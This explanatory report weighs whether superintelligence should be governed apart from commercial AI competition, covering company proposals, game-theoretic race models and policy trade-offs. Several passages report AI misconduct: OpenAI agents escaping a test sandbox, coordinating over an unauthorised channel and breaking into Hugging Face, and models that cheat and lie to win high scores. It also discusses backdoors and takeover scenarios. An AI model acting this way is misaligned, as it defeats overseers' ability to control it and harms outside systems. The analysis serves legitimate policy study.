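# Whether superintelligence should be governed separately from commercial AI competition

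## What would it mean to govern superintelligence separately?

Companies and countries compete for customers, revenue and market share in artificial intelligence, much as they do in phones or aircraft. A few also compete to be first to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. Whether this second race needs its own rules, institutions or prohibitions is now an open policy question, and some of the competitors have addressed it. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. They write that they view AI through "three overlapping lenses: commercial, national, and human". In their view, commercial competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps to keep power from concentrating,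 while countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. The human lens covers the interest everyone shares in responsible development as superintelligence gets closer. They conclude that AI developers should keep competing commercially and nationally while working together on common standards for superintelligence.

This case for separation has a difficulty, because common standards would hold back the most capable systems, which a country may want for its own security. The proposal describes its lenses as overlapping but doesn't say which takes priority where they overlap. It does propose limiting how far superintelligence may exceed people and requiring proof of safeguards before each new step up in capability. Altman described the proposal on X as "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, as NDTV Profit reported in *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence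 Control Question* (2026).

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that roughly matches humans across most cognitive tasks. For example, a single AGI system could keep a firm's accounts, draft its contracts and debug its software about as well as the people who now do those jobs. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses humans. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, says it might take the form of billions of AI agents, each able to outdo the top human experts in nearly every field and think far faster. His lectures of November 2026 appear in Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*.

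Writers don't distinguish consistently between AGI and superintelligence. Some journalists define AGI as AI that is smarter than humans, which is already close to superintelligence. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders defined superintelligence only as AI dramatically more capable than AGI, and The Decoder complained at the time, in *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*, that they had left the term unspecified. Two people can therefore agree to "stop before AGI" or "regulate superintelligence" while having different systems in mind.

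Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and to the few companies that build them. According to *AI #197*, one of Mowshowitz's weekly surveys of the field, the newest frontier model in early December 2026 was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Neon were about as recent. The group changes every few months, so a rule for "frontier AI" and a rule for "superintelligence" would cover different things even if both applied to the same model when they took effect.

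Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI. This term also has a loose sense and a strict one. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses it for any process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI, so an agent that monitors a training run for a human researcher already counts. In the strict sense, called full recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs and builds its successor without human involvement, which nobody claims to have achieved yet.

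Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. Small failures are common. Christiano argues that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them, and that penalising the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. The open research problem is how to align systems much smarter than the people supervising them. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a new team and committed a fifth of its computing power to solving this problem within four years, by mid-2027 (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023).

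Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open models. *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (Exame, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated over an unauthorised channel and about 700 joined the break-in. Christiano thinks the episode followed almost the same course as an AI takeover attempt would, but lacked two main escalations: the agents did not see humans as obstacles to overcome, and they had no ambition to take over completely. The episode is only a partial example of loss of control because OpenAI could still pause the training and evaluation of its most capable models, and did so in September.

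### Where frontier systems stand in late 2026

No public evidence shows that any existing system is superintelligent. People disagree about how fast AI is approaching superintelligence, and some of the best evidence is secret.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying how much Anthropic's own models speed up its research. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on a broad index of benchmarks have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate for Anthropic's models since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Human researchers remain in control of the process and use the models largely as assistants. These findings deserve some caution because Anthropic exercised its right to redact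 the report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, so outsiders can't check most of the basis for the conclusion.

OpenAI's figures are also internal, and look more modest. Its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%. Success rates varied widely by type of work, with 79% at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing the code that serves finished models. According to Exame, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributes the company's faster progress in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and to a lesser extent to automation. The two leading companies seem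 to have sped up for somewhat different reasons, or they measure the reasons differently.

People reach very different forecasts from roughly this evidence. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the Anthropic study, calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, what she calls a "naive" extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Naam responds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real work inside OpenAI and Google is much messier than benchmark tasks, and that the gap between forecasts and observed performance keeps widening. METR's update of 20 November partly supports both. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report fast gains that are getting harder to measure. Yet when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff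 judged none of the evaluations useful, as Newsroom America noted in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An AI that cannot yet design a useful evaluation is some way from replacing the people who do, but no one knows how long that will stay true, given that OpenAI's success rates at least doubled in seven months.

### Three things "separately" can mean

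Governing superintelligence separately could mean three very different things: separate rules, a separate regulator or a separate developer.

Separate rules would leave AI companies as they are and attach extra conditions to part of what they do. A chemical company, for example, can sell paint to anyone but needs a licence for explosives. OpenAI proposes something similar in its November essay, with the same laboratories selling the same products but following common standards once a model passes a certain level. The conditions could range from a duty to report to a flat ban. A ban on building superintelligence would still count as a separate rule, because the companies could carry on with everything else. Any version needs a defined threshold and somebody able to tell whether a model has passed it.

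A separate regulator or treaty would add an institution with its own mandate and inspectors. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities across borders. An international body could oversee laboratories in many countries, whereas a national agency has no power over those abroad. A separate body could also focus on preventing catastrophe, while one that also had to handle copyright, chatbot behavior and hiring software might have little attention left for it.

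A separate developer would be a state or group of states that takes over the work from competing companies. This can restrain the race or intensify it, depending on who joins. If the leading companies and governments merge their efforts into one international project, no member has a rival to beat. A national project would still compete, and with a government's budget. In late 2024 a commission of the US Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project" for general AI, named after the American programme that built the atomic bomb, according to *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), a Common Dreams opinion piece hostile to the idea. That plan would largely separate superintelligence from commerce without slowing its development.

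Someone can support one of these without supporting the others. A person can want strict rules above some threshold, think an existing ministry should enforce them, and regard a government laboratory as the worst outcome. Objections can also be stronger against one than another. If the same chips and models serve both races, that weakens the case for separate rules and almost defeats the case for a separate developer, which would have to take over the chips and models that commercial customers use.

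### Where the idea comes from

All three meanings appear in *Governance of superintelligence*, a short statement that Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then leading figures at OpenAI, published on 22 May 2023. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They wrote that society should mitigate the risks of existing AI, but that superintelligence would need "special treatment and coordination".

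They wanted the leading developers to coordinate. Major governments could set up a joint project that many current efforts would join, or the developers could agree to limit how fast capability grows at the frontier each year. They also expected the world to need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. Any effort above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power, would answer to an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. They wanted that authority to concentrate on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or its future, and to leave questions such as what an AI may say to individual countries. Finally, they said that somebody had to solve the technical problem of making a superintelligence safe.

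"Governance of superintelligence", which OpenAI published in May 2023, proposed that companies and open-source projects be allowed to build models below a capability threshold without licences or audits. It argued that the risks of existing systems seemed comparable to those of other internet technologies, and that applying the same standards to weaker technology would "water down the focus" on the systems that worried OpenAI. The proposal exempted everything OpenAI was selling at the time. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a good reason to look closely at where any company proposes to set the threshold.

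OpenAI's leaders changed their position on superintelligence substantially between the two statements. In 2023 they wrote that stopping it would be risky and difficult, would take something like a global surveillance regime and might fail even then, "so we have to get it right". In 2026 they wrote that they would rather never build it than build it in a way that surrenders human control. They had earlier treated safety as a technical problem to solve, but by 2026 they held that even a perfectly aligned system might escape control if it were far enough beyond human understanding. Their proposals for institutions have become more modest, however, as the November essay calls for common standards among developers and does not repeat the request for an international inspectorate.

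The other main source of the idea is Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the development of uncontrollable AI. Tegmark (2023) called the race between nations for AGI a suicide race, and *The Hopium Wars* (2024) sets out the argument at length. In it he argues against the "entente" strategy of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in which a coalition of democracies scales up quickly, denies chips to its adversaries and uses the lead to gain military superiority. Tegmark expects China to respond in kind and both sides to cut corners on safety. He argues that the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, whereas both sides in a suicide race lose massively as soon as either one finishes. He considers the AGI race a suicide race because he thinks developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to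 control it.

He gives the opposite advice for AI that people can control, which he calls tool AI. He wants its development to go "full steam ahead", subject to national safety standards like those for medicines and aircraft. Countries would compete with these tools and grow rich from them. AGI would have to wait until its makers could show quantitatively that it was safe, as reactor builders must show that the chance of a meltdown is below 0.0001% a year. At a conference in Lisbon in November 2024, he responded to critics who say that nobody can separate beneficial AI from harmful AI. According to Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI*, he compared AI to biotechnology, where safety rules and a ban on human cloning have not stopped people from getting vaccines.

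Tegmark and OpenAI therefore both want vigorous competition on one side of a line and restraint on the other, but they draw the line in different places. Tegmark defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least at human level, and would stop there because nobody has proved it can be controlled. OpenAI's special regime is for systems well beyond that level. Tegmark doesn't strictly need a separate regime, since one tiered set of safety standards would cover everything and AGI would fail to meet them. His contrast also depends on a factual premise about control. A government that thinks it has a fair chance of controlling what it builds will see the same race as an ordinary arms race that it could win. Amodei has since moved some way towards restraint, and in September 2026 he called on all frontier laboratories to slow down.

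### Two questions

The dispute contains two questions that people often answer as if they were one.

A company that loses customers this year can win them back next year. The case for governing superintelligence separately holds only if the race to build it works differently, either because whoever finishes first settles the outcome for good or because everyone loses when anyone finishes. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, describes the AI contest as an "infinite game" with no dramatic finish line, in the words of Gulf News' *Who controls AI rules?*. If he is right, the case for separate governance is much weaker.

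Whether superintelligence can be governed separately from commercial AI is a question about laws, measurements, companies and chips. Showing that the race to superintelligence differs in kind from commercial competition does not answer it. Someone can consistently believe that the race is uniquely dangerous and that no regulator could ever separate it from the business of selling AI. That person faces an unpleasant choice between applying the rules meant for superintelligence to the whole AI industry and letting the dangerous race run under the rules for ordinary products.

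## Why might a race to superintelligence differ from competition for customers?

The argument that the race to superintelligence differs in kind from ordinary business has four premises: one competitor may win everything; a failed attempt would harm people who took no part in the race; that harm may be permanent; and the lawsuits, product recalls and lost customers that normally punish a careless company would come too late to correct it. Ordinary markets sometimes meet one or two of these conditions, so the argument depends largely on whether all four hold together.

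### A prize for one competitor

Companies that come second in a product market usually survive. Apple and Samsung have competed for smartphone buyers since around 2010, and both still profit from selling phones. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) contrasts this kind of rivalry, in which firms keep roughly proportional positions, with a race for advanced AI, whose winner might control entire markets or dominate other countries.

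The winner of a race to superintelligence might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", the standard term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let a project dominate the world. Such a project would have far more power than a monopoly, because nobody could fine it or break it up. Google has led web search for two decades, but courts can still fine it and governments could break it up.

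Bostrom thought the outcome would depend largely on how quickly AI improves once it approaches human level. Suppose two laboratories each double the capability of their AI every year, and one is a year ahead. The leader's AI stays twice as capable. Now suppose that at some level AI takes over the research and the doubling time falls to a month. The leader reaches that level a year before its rival, and in that year its AI doubles twelve times, becoming about 4,000 times as capable as the rival's. If progress stays slow, rivals have years to copy the leader or hire away its staff, and several projects may reach superintelligence at about the same time. *The Tragedy of Productivity* concedes that the winner-take-all assumption would fail in that case, and also if spies or independent researchers spread the capabilities.

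In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a huge economic and military lead from AGI would not let a state safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. AGI would not enable a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power, he says, because the attacker could never test its plan in the real world and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random or disconnect them from networks. A perfect defence against retaliation would run into similar problems. This is a good reason to doubt that a state with AGI could conquer the world. The argument is weaker for superintelligence, whose abilities are harder to bound, and it gives countries without nuclear weapons little reassurance.

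Leaders may also race for a prize that doesn't exist. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, points out that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology. A government that fears its rival will soon be able to disarm it in a first strike may attack to prevent this, even if such a strike is technically impossible. Mistakenly believing that only one side can win could make the race dangerous, but in that case the remedy might be better information about what AI can do.

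### Harm that nobody can correct afterwards

Boeing's 737 Max is an example of how markets and laws correct a dangerous product. Boeing rushed the aircraft to market to compete with Airbus, and a flawed flight-control system contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft. Boeing redesigned the software and paid billions of dollars, and some airlines cancelled their orders. This came too late for the victims but protected later passengers.

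Grounding the aircraft worked because regulators still had power over Boeing and a grounded aircraft stays on the ground. A superintelligent system that had escaped human control might have copied itself to computers its developer doesn't own, and would resist attempts to shut it down. If it had killed everyone, lawsuits would be impossible. People who make this argument are concerned with the point after which pausing a system would no longer work. They don't claim that every AI failure is like this, since OpenAI could still pause its models after the Hugging Face break-in.

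The threat of liability weakens well before that point, because a company can't pay more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% risk of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but the company can lose only its own value, so its expected loss is $10 billion. If it cares only about money, it will take the risk for any gain above that. Insurance requirements could narrow this gap for accidents of moderate size, but no insurer could cover the end of civilisation.

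The case for treating superintelligence differently from other products is that people might not survive the first serious mistake, so rules would have to work before anyone had seen the harm they were meant to prevent. Harm to outsiders doesn't set superintelligence apart by itself, because ordinary products cause it too. Oil companies sold leaded petrol for decades, and it poisoned children whose parents never owned a car. Carbon dioxide from burning fuel will affect people who are not yet born, and some of the damage, such as the extinction of species, is permanent. Governments have responded to such harms with bans, taxes and emission limits, without concluding that oil companies were in a special kind of race. Lead levels in children's blood fell after governments banned leaded petrol. Governments could respond this way because people survived the mistakes and learned from them.

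Competition for customers and a race to superintelligence may still cause harm for the same reason. Miles Brundage, who also wrote for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that fierce rivalry already leads AI companies to cut corners on safety and security. He expects the consequences to grow from flawed consumer products to catastrophic security failures as AI systems become more capable. In his view, then, the two differ in how much damage cutting corners can do.

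Ordinary competition might also cause a permanent loss of human control, without any race to be first. *The Silent Consensus*, a personal essay by an OpenAI employee, describes a firm whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts, allocate capital and run factories better than people can. If human managers only slow the firm down, its owners have a strong incentive to leave management to the AI systems. Once this has happened across the economy, markets may come to serve machines as much as people. People would lose control without an accident and without anyone gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The essay doesn't provide evidence that this will happen, but if the scenario is realistic, a rule that applied only to the race for superintelligence would not cover one way of permanently losing control. A gradual loss of control would, however, leave more time to notice and respond than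 a sudden one.

### Opposite reasons for calling the race special

People who think the race is special often disagree about why. In *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 2026), Amadori, Behrens and colleagues sort experts' public statements into three doctrines: dominance, extinction and replacement.

Believers in dominance expect the first developer of superintelligence to keep control of it and gain a decisive strategic advantage. In their view, AI that does AI research will turn even a small lead into one that nobody can close. They expect the leader to then use its AI to develop new weapons, such as vast coordinated swarms of drones or cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate. It could then make its lead permanent by using threats or attacks to force every other country to stop its own AI programme.

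People who expect superintelligence to cause human extinction largely agree about how fast AI will progress and how powerful it will become, but disagree about whether people will be able to control it. They think developers are not on track to solve alignment in time, and that once somebody switches on a misaligned superintelligence, nobody will be able to change its goals or take back control. In their view, most goals would lead it to acquire energy and computing power, and eventually to take resources that people need to live.

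People who expect dominance and people who expect extinction both regard the race as exceptional. The first group thinks it matters enormously who wins, because the winner gets everything, while the second thinks it hardly matters, because this is what Tegmark calls a suicide race. A government therefore can't decide whether to speed up or stop just by accepting that the race is different. People who hold the replacement doctrine expect neither outcome. They think AI will take over many or even most jobs, but that separate countries and a recognisable economy will survive. They see AI as a "standard" technological race, in which a country should stay competitive for the sake of its prosperity.

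Dominance could endanger a democracy because, as Amadori and colleagues note, whoever controls a superintelligence could overthrow the government that paid for it. For example, an engineer or a hacker might insert a hidden backdoor and use it to carry out what some writers call a "snap coup". The single winner might then be a handful of people rather than the country that finished first.

The three groups overlap. The survey cites Anthropic's Dario Amodei on the self-reinforcing lead that the dominance view predicts, and uses one of his essays to illustrate the replacement view. It also lists his estimate of a 10–25% chance of catastrophe, which includes deliberate misuse. Two of its four authors work for ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence, and the other two work for the AI safety company Conjecture. The survey collects published statements rather than polling experts,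 so it can't show how many experts hold each view.

### Why a leader cuts corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses game theory to work out how much safety a team would give up to finish first. It appeared as a technical report of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, then in a journal in 2016.

In the model, each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is also the probability that the AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster for everybody. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad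 as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows how capable the other is, and the leader is ahead by d. Once the leader has chosen a safety level s, the follower can accept defeat. The leader then succeeds with probability s, so the follower expects a payoff of (1 − e)s. Alternatively, the follower can undercut the leader by taking fewer precautions. It has to make up the gap d, so it must lower its own safety to just below s − d, and its expected payoff is just below s − d as well. Undercutting is worthwhile if

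s − d > (1 − e)s,

which simplifies to s > d/e. The leader therefore chooses s = d/e, the highest level of safety that the follower has no reason to undercut, or s = 1 if d/e is above 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for teams that know each other's capabilities.

Suppose the leader is ahead by d = 0.2. If e = 1, it chooses a safety level of s = 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If e = 0.5, it chooses s = 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. At that level, the follower's expected payoff is 0.2 whether it undercuts the leader or accepts defeat. The leader would prefer to be more careful, but if it raised its safety level to 0.5, the follower could win with a level of 0.3, and the leader's expected payoff would drop from 0.4 to 0.15. The leader can take every precaution only when e is 0.2 or lower. The threat of being undercut determines how safe the leader makes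 its AI, even though the follower never builds anything in this game.

The result depends heavily on e, the model's measure of how badly each side wants to avoid losing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Those officials would have a high e. Buyers and sellers of ordinary goods rarely do, since a carmaker that loses a customer to Toyota doesn't see the sale of a safe Toyota as a disaster.

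Armstrong and colleagues also studied the effect of adding teams or giving them more information. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is low, a team gains more by dropping precautions than by being skilful. With μ = 0.5, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
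|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 80% | 86% | 83% |
| 5 | 1 | 90% | 92% | 92% |

Extra teams increase the risk in every row of the table. When teams know everyone's capability, for instance, a larger field makes it more likely that the second team is close behind the first. Extra teams reduce the risk only if each team knows just its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. The reduction is small, from about 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five when μ = 4 and e = 0.5.

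The authors were surprised to find that the risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows its rival is close has a reason to hurry. The authors concluded that merging teams and building trust between them would reduce the risk, but sharing information about capabilities could increase it.

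### What newer models revise

The model has one round and one winner, and the teams cannot see whether the others are slowing down. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 change at least one of these assumptions.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) replace the sliding scale of safety with a choice between racing and pausing. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racer wins. They give a safe win a value of 1, a safe loss a value of 1 − W and a catastrophe a value of −C, where W is the winner's advantage. They present the possibility that C is greater than 1 as a departure from Armstrong and colleagues. The difference is smaller than it looks, because the older model could already represent great fear of disaster as low enmity. The new payoffs can be rescaled into the older ones by setting enmity, e, to W/(1 + C). A side that fears catastrophe four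 times as much as it values winning therefore has an enmity of at most 0.2, the level at which the leader in the earlier example could take every precaution.

More usefully, the paper also shows that each side's choice can depend on what it expects the other to do. For two evenly matched competitors, with the winner's advantage at its maximum of 1 and little uncertainty about whether the technology is possible, the paper's formulas give two cut-offs for C. Below about 1.6, both sides race. Above about 8.9, both pause whatever the other does. Between those values, each side does what it expects the other to do. Reducing the winner's advantage to 0.7 lowers the cut-offs to about 0.8 and 5.9, so a smaller advantage makes a pause easier to sustain. If the competitors are unequal, the leader may pause while the follower races. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of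 its seven authors are affiliated with Tegmark's Future of Life Institute.

In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum object to the common picture of the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They argue that advocates of racing overestimate its gains and overlook that it makes opponents more likely to race too. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman had earlier described the problem as one of trust.

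*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a strictly winner-takes-all race and reaches a bleaker result. A catastrophe harms the winner and the loser equally, so that harm appears in everyone's payoffs and cancels out of the decision to race. Someone who expects a rival to build the same dangerous system anyway gains no safety by holding back. The cancellation fails if slowing down makes a catastrophe less likely or persuades the rival to slow down too, and much of the disagreement between these models is about whether it does either.

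In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much of the danger in the race comes from the prize for winning. The paper considers three laboratories that divide their computing power between customers, safety and capability research during a takeoff period. This period starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any one laboratory destroys the future value of all three. If they survive, one wins a commercial prize, and a laboratory that reaches the end of the period earlier is more likely to win.

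Gan then calculates how much a month's delay must reduce the total hazard before a laboratory accepts it. If one rule bound all three laboratories, a 0.25% reduction would be enough to make up for receiving the profits a month later. A laboratory deciding on its own requires an 8.3% reduction. Of that, 0.25% still makes up for the delay in profits, 0.5% is added because the laboratory counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates, and 7.5% because waiting gives its rivals a better chance at the prize.

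| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three race, but arriving early doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Three race, with half the reward for speed | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Two laboratories race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
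| Four or five race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Removing the reward for speed eliminates 63 of the 69 percentage points of risk that a common rule would eliminate, or about 91%. But if the laboratories first had to count all the danger they create, the risk would already fall to 33%, and removing the reward would then account for only 39% of the 69 points. The average over both orders is 65%, or 44% if one assumes a 25% risk at full speed. Because the two causes multiply each other, any single figure for the importance of the reward is somewhat arbitrary.

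These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the strength of the contest so that the racing laboratories would use half their computing power for capability research. If the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no strength of contest produces that split. The model also excludes customer revenue during the takeoff from the laboratories' payoffs, which is a serious omission for anyone comparing the two races.

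Gan's results support the older warning about extra competitors, with a qualification. If every added laboratory brings its own hazard, each one may race less hard as the field grows, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, from one laboratory to five. Gan reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about information from Armstrong and colleagues, in whose model teams learn how large the lead is and keep it. In Gan's model, if every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. Real publication is slower and less complete, and it also helps foreign rivals.

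### A race without a single winner

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the race has a single winner, which critics dispute. Their model shows what would follow if that assumption were true, but it can't be evidence that it is. Two papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh drop the assumption. In these papers, firms earn profits continuously, as companies do in an ordinary market. Each firm earns more when its own technology improves and less when its rival's does, and a disaster would end the profits of both.

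In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that such firms may still develop the technology until disaster is certain. In their model, each firm decides when to stop and can't start again. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where a firm would want to stop once its rival had. At that point, either firm can stop first and rely on the other to follow. If the news travels slowly, the firm that stops first loses profits while its rival continues, so both may race forever. This qualifies the claim that information is dangerous, since knowing that a rival has stopped can help both firms.

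The outcome also depends on how much each firm trusts that its rival is willing to stop at all. Low trust leads to disaster in every equilibrium of a simplified version of the model, while high trust makes an endless race between two sensible firms very unlikely. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can at first make matters worse, because each firm then loses little by waiting for the other to stop first. Executives describe their own position in similar terms. Asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor also paused, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said "I think so". Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to achieve.

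In a second model, firms can pause and resume development while safety research advances at a steady rate. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, compare two simple strategies, racing and pacing. Under pacing, the leader waits for safety research to catch up. They show that only racing is stable when the risk of disaster is low, either strategy can be stable at intermediate risk, and only pacing is stable at high risk. Secret progress makes pacing harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival can respond.

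The firms judge risk by the profits they would lose in a disaster and ignore everyone else's losses. A risk that is low enough for two companies to keep racing could therefore be far too high for the public. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they took any of the wider losses into account. Harm to outsiders gives governments a reason to intervene even if nobody can win a decisive strategic advantage.

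These results strengthen the argument that a race to superintelligence is especially dangerous, but they also make that race harder to distinguish from competition for customers. A single prize makes companies race faster, as Gan's figures illustrate, but companies that compete only for continuing profits can end up in the same trap. The market OpenAI prefers, in which many companies succeed, would therefore be safer than a race with a "sole winner" but would not remove the problem. OpenAI says in its November essay that it increasingly makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and that its September pause hurt its competitive position. Companies can face both problems in ordinary commercial competition.

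## When do the two races call for opposite policies?

A government that wants its AI companies to win customers tries to spread AI widely by promoting adoption and exports, and by protecting competition so that prices stay low. A government that worries about superintelligence wants limits on the most capable systems, a way to verify that developers respect them, few copies outside anyone's control, and more time for safety research. These aims conflict over the most capable models and the chips used to train them, but not over most uses of AI. A hospital that schedules its nurses with AI, for example, helps the industry grow without bringing superintelligence much closer.

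*AI wars*, a July 2026 opinion column in the Hindustan Times, describes a split between those who think the race for superintelligence is all that matters and those who think the contest now is to spread good-enough AI through the economy. The columnist expects governments to regulate work on the most advanced capabilities, or even subordinate it to national security, while lesser systems transform ordinary business. Whether or not they do, at least five policy choices already depend on which of the two aims a government puts first.

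| Choice | Advice for winning customers | Advice for reducing the risk from superintelligence | Where the aims can agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip exports | Sell widely, so that foreign developers build on American hardware | Restrict large clusters and keep track of where they are | Sell trusted buyers chips that report their location |
| Open-weight models | Publish them, so that they spread quickly and cheaply | Don't publish dangerous models, because nobody can recall them | Publish weaker models |
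| Speed of release | Release early and learn from customers | Test first, and control use inside the company too | Give early access to people who fix security flaws |
| Agreements between rivals | Forbid them, so that companies keep competing | Encourage joint limits and stopping rules | Share information about threats |
| Public money for data centres | Build fast, so that computing gets cheaper | Pay only for sites that accept inspection and limits | Attach security conditions to the money |

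### Open models, release dates and data centres

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can run or modify it. Customers like such models because they are cheap and can run on the customer's own computers. According to the Hindustan Times column, even Fortune 500 companies are turning to Chinese open-weight models, partly to avoid exposing their data to the big American laboratories. A country that keeps all its models closed leaves this market to others. *What policy interventions for a competitive AI sector* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, includes loss of access to open models among the potential harms it examines.

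Publishing a model is a problem for superintelligence policy because it can't be undone. If someone discovers a year later that the model can help to design a virus, its developer can't withdraw the copies, and users can retrain it to remove its safeguards. According to Scott's *Beyond the Space Race*, a 2024 report that the US government commissioned from the firm Gladstone AI recommended banning the publication of frontier models' parameters, with jail as a possible penalty. The aims conflict only over models capable enough to be dangerous, but those models would also win the most users.

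On speed of release, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argues that laboratories already have a strong incentive to correct how their models behave, because consumers will never buy a dangerous product (reported in Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence*). That incentive works for faults that customers notice, such as a coding assistant deleting their files, but less well for models that aren't on sale. About 95% of the agents that escaped in the Hugging Face incident ran an internal OpenAI research model, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, so delaying that model's release would not have prevented their escape.

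European law has the same gap. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce risks and report incidents. But Huijts points out in *Pacing Frontier AI Models* that the Act mostly doesn't cover internal research models or testing before a product goes on sale. A rule about releases therefore protects customers better than it restrains a race to superintelligence, which laboratories could run almost entirely in private.

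A staged release can serve both aims. Anthropic held back its Mythos model in early 2026 so companies could fix the security flaws it had revealed. But withholding a model also limits exports. In June the US government restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI after US blocks Anthropic models* (Newman, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's digital chief, replied that Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk. *Europa ve "poco realista" la propuesta de Anthropic de un acuerdo global* (Diario de Ibiza, 2026) reports that by mid-September the EU's cybersecurity agency was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in European systems.

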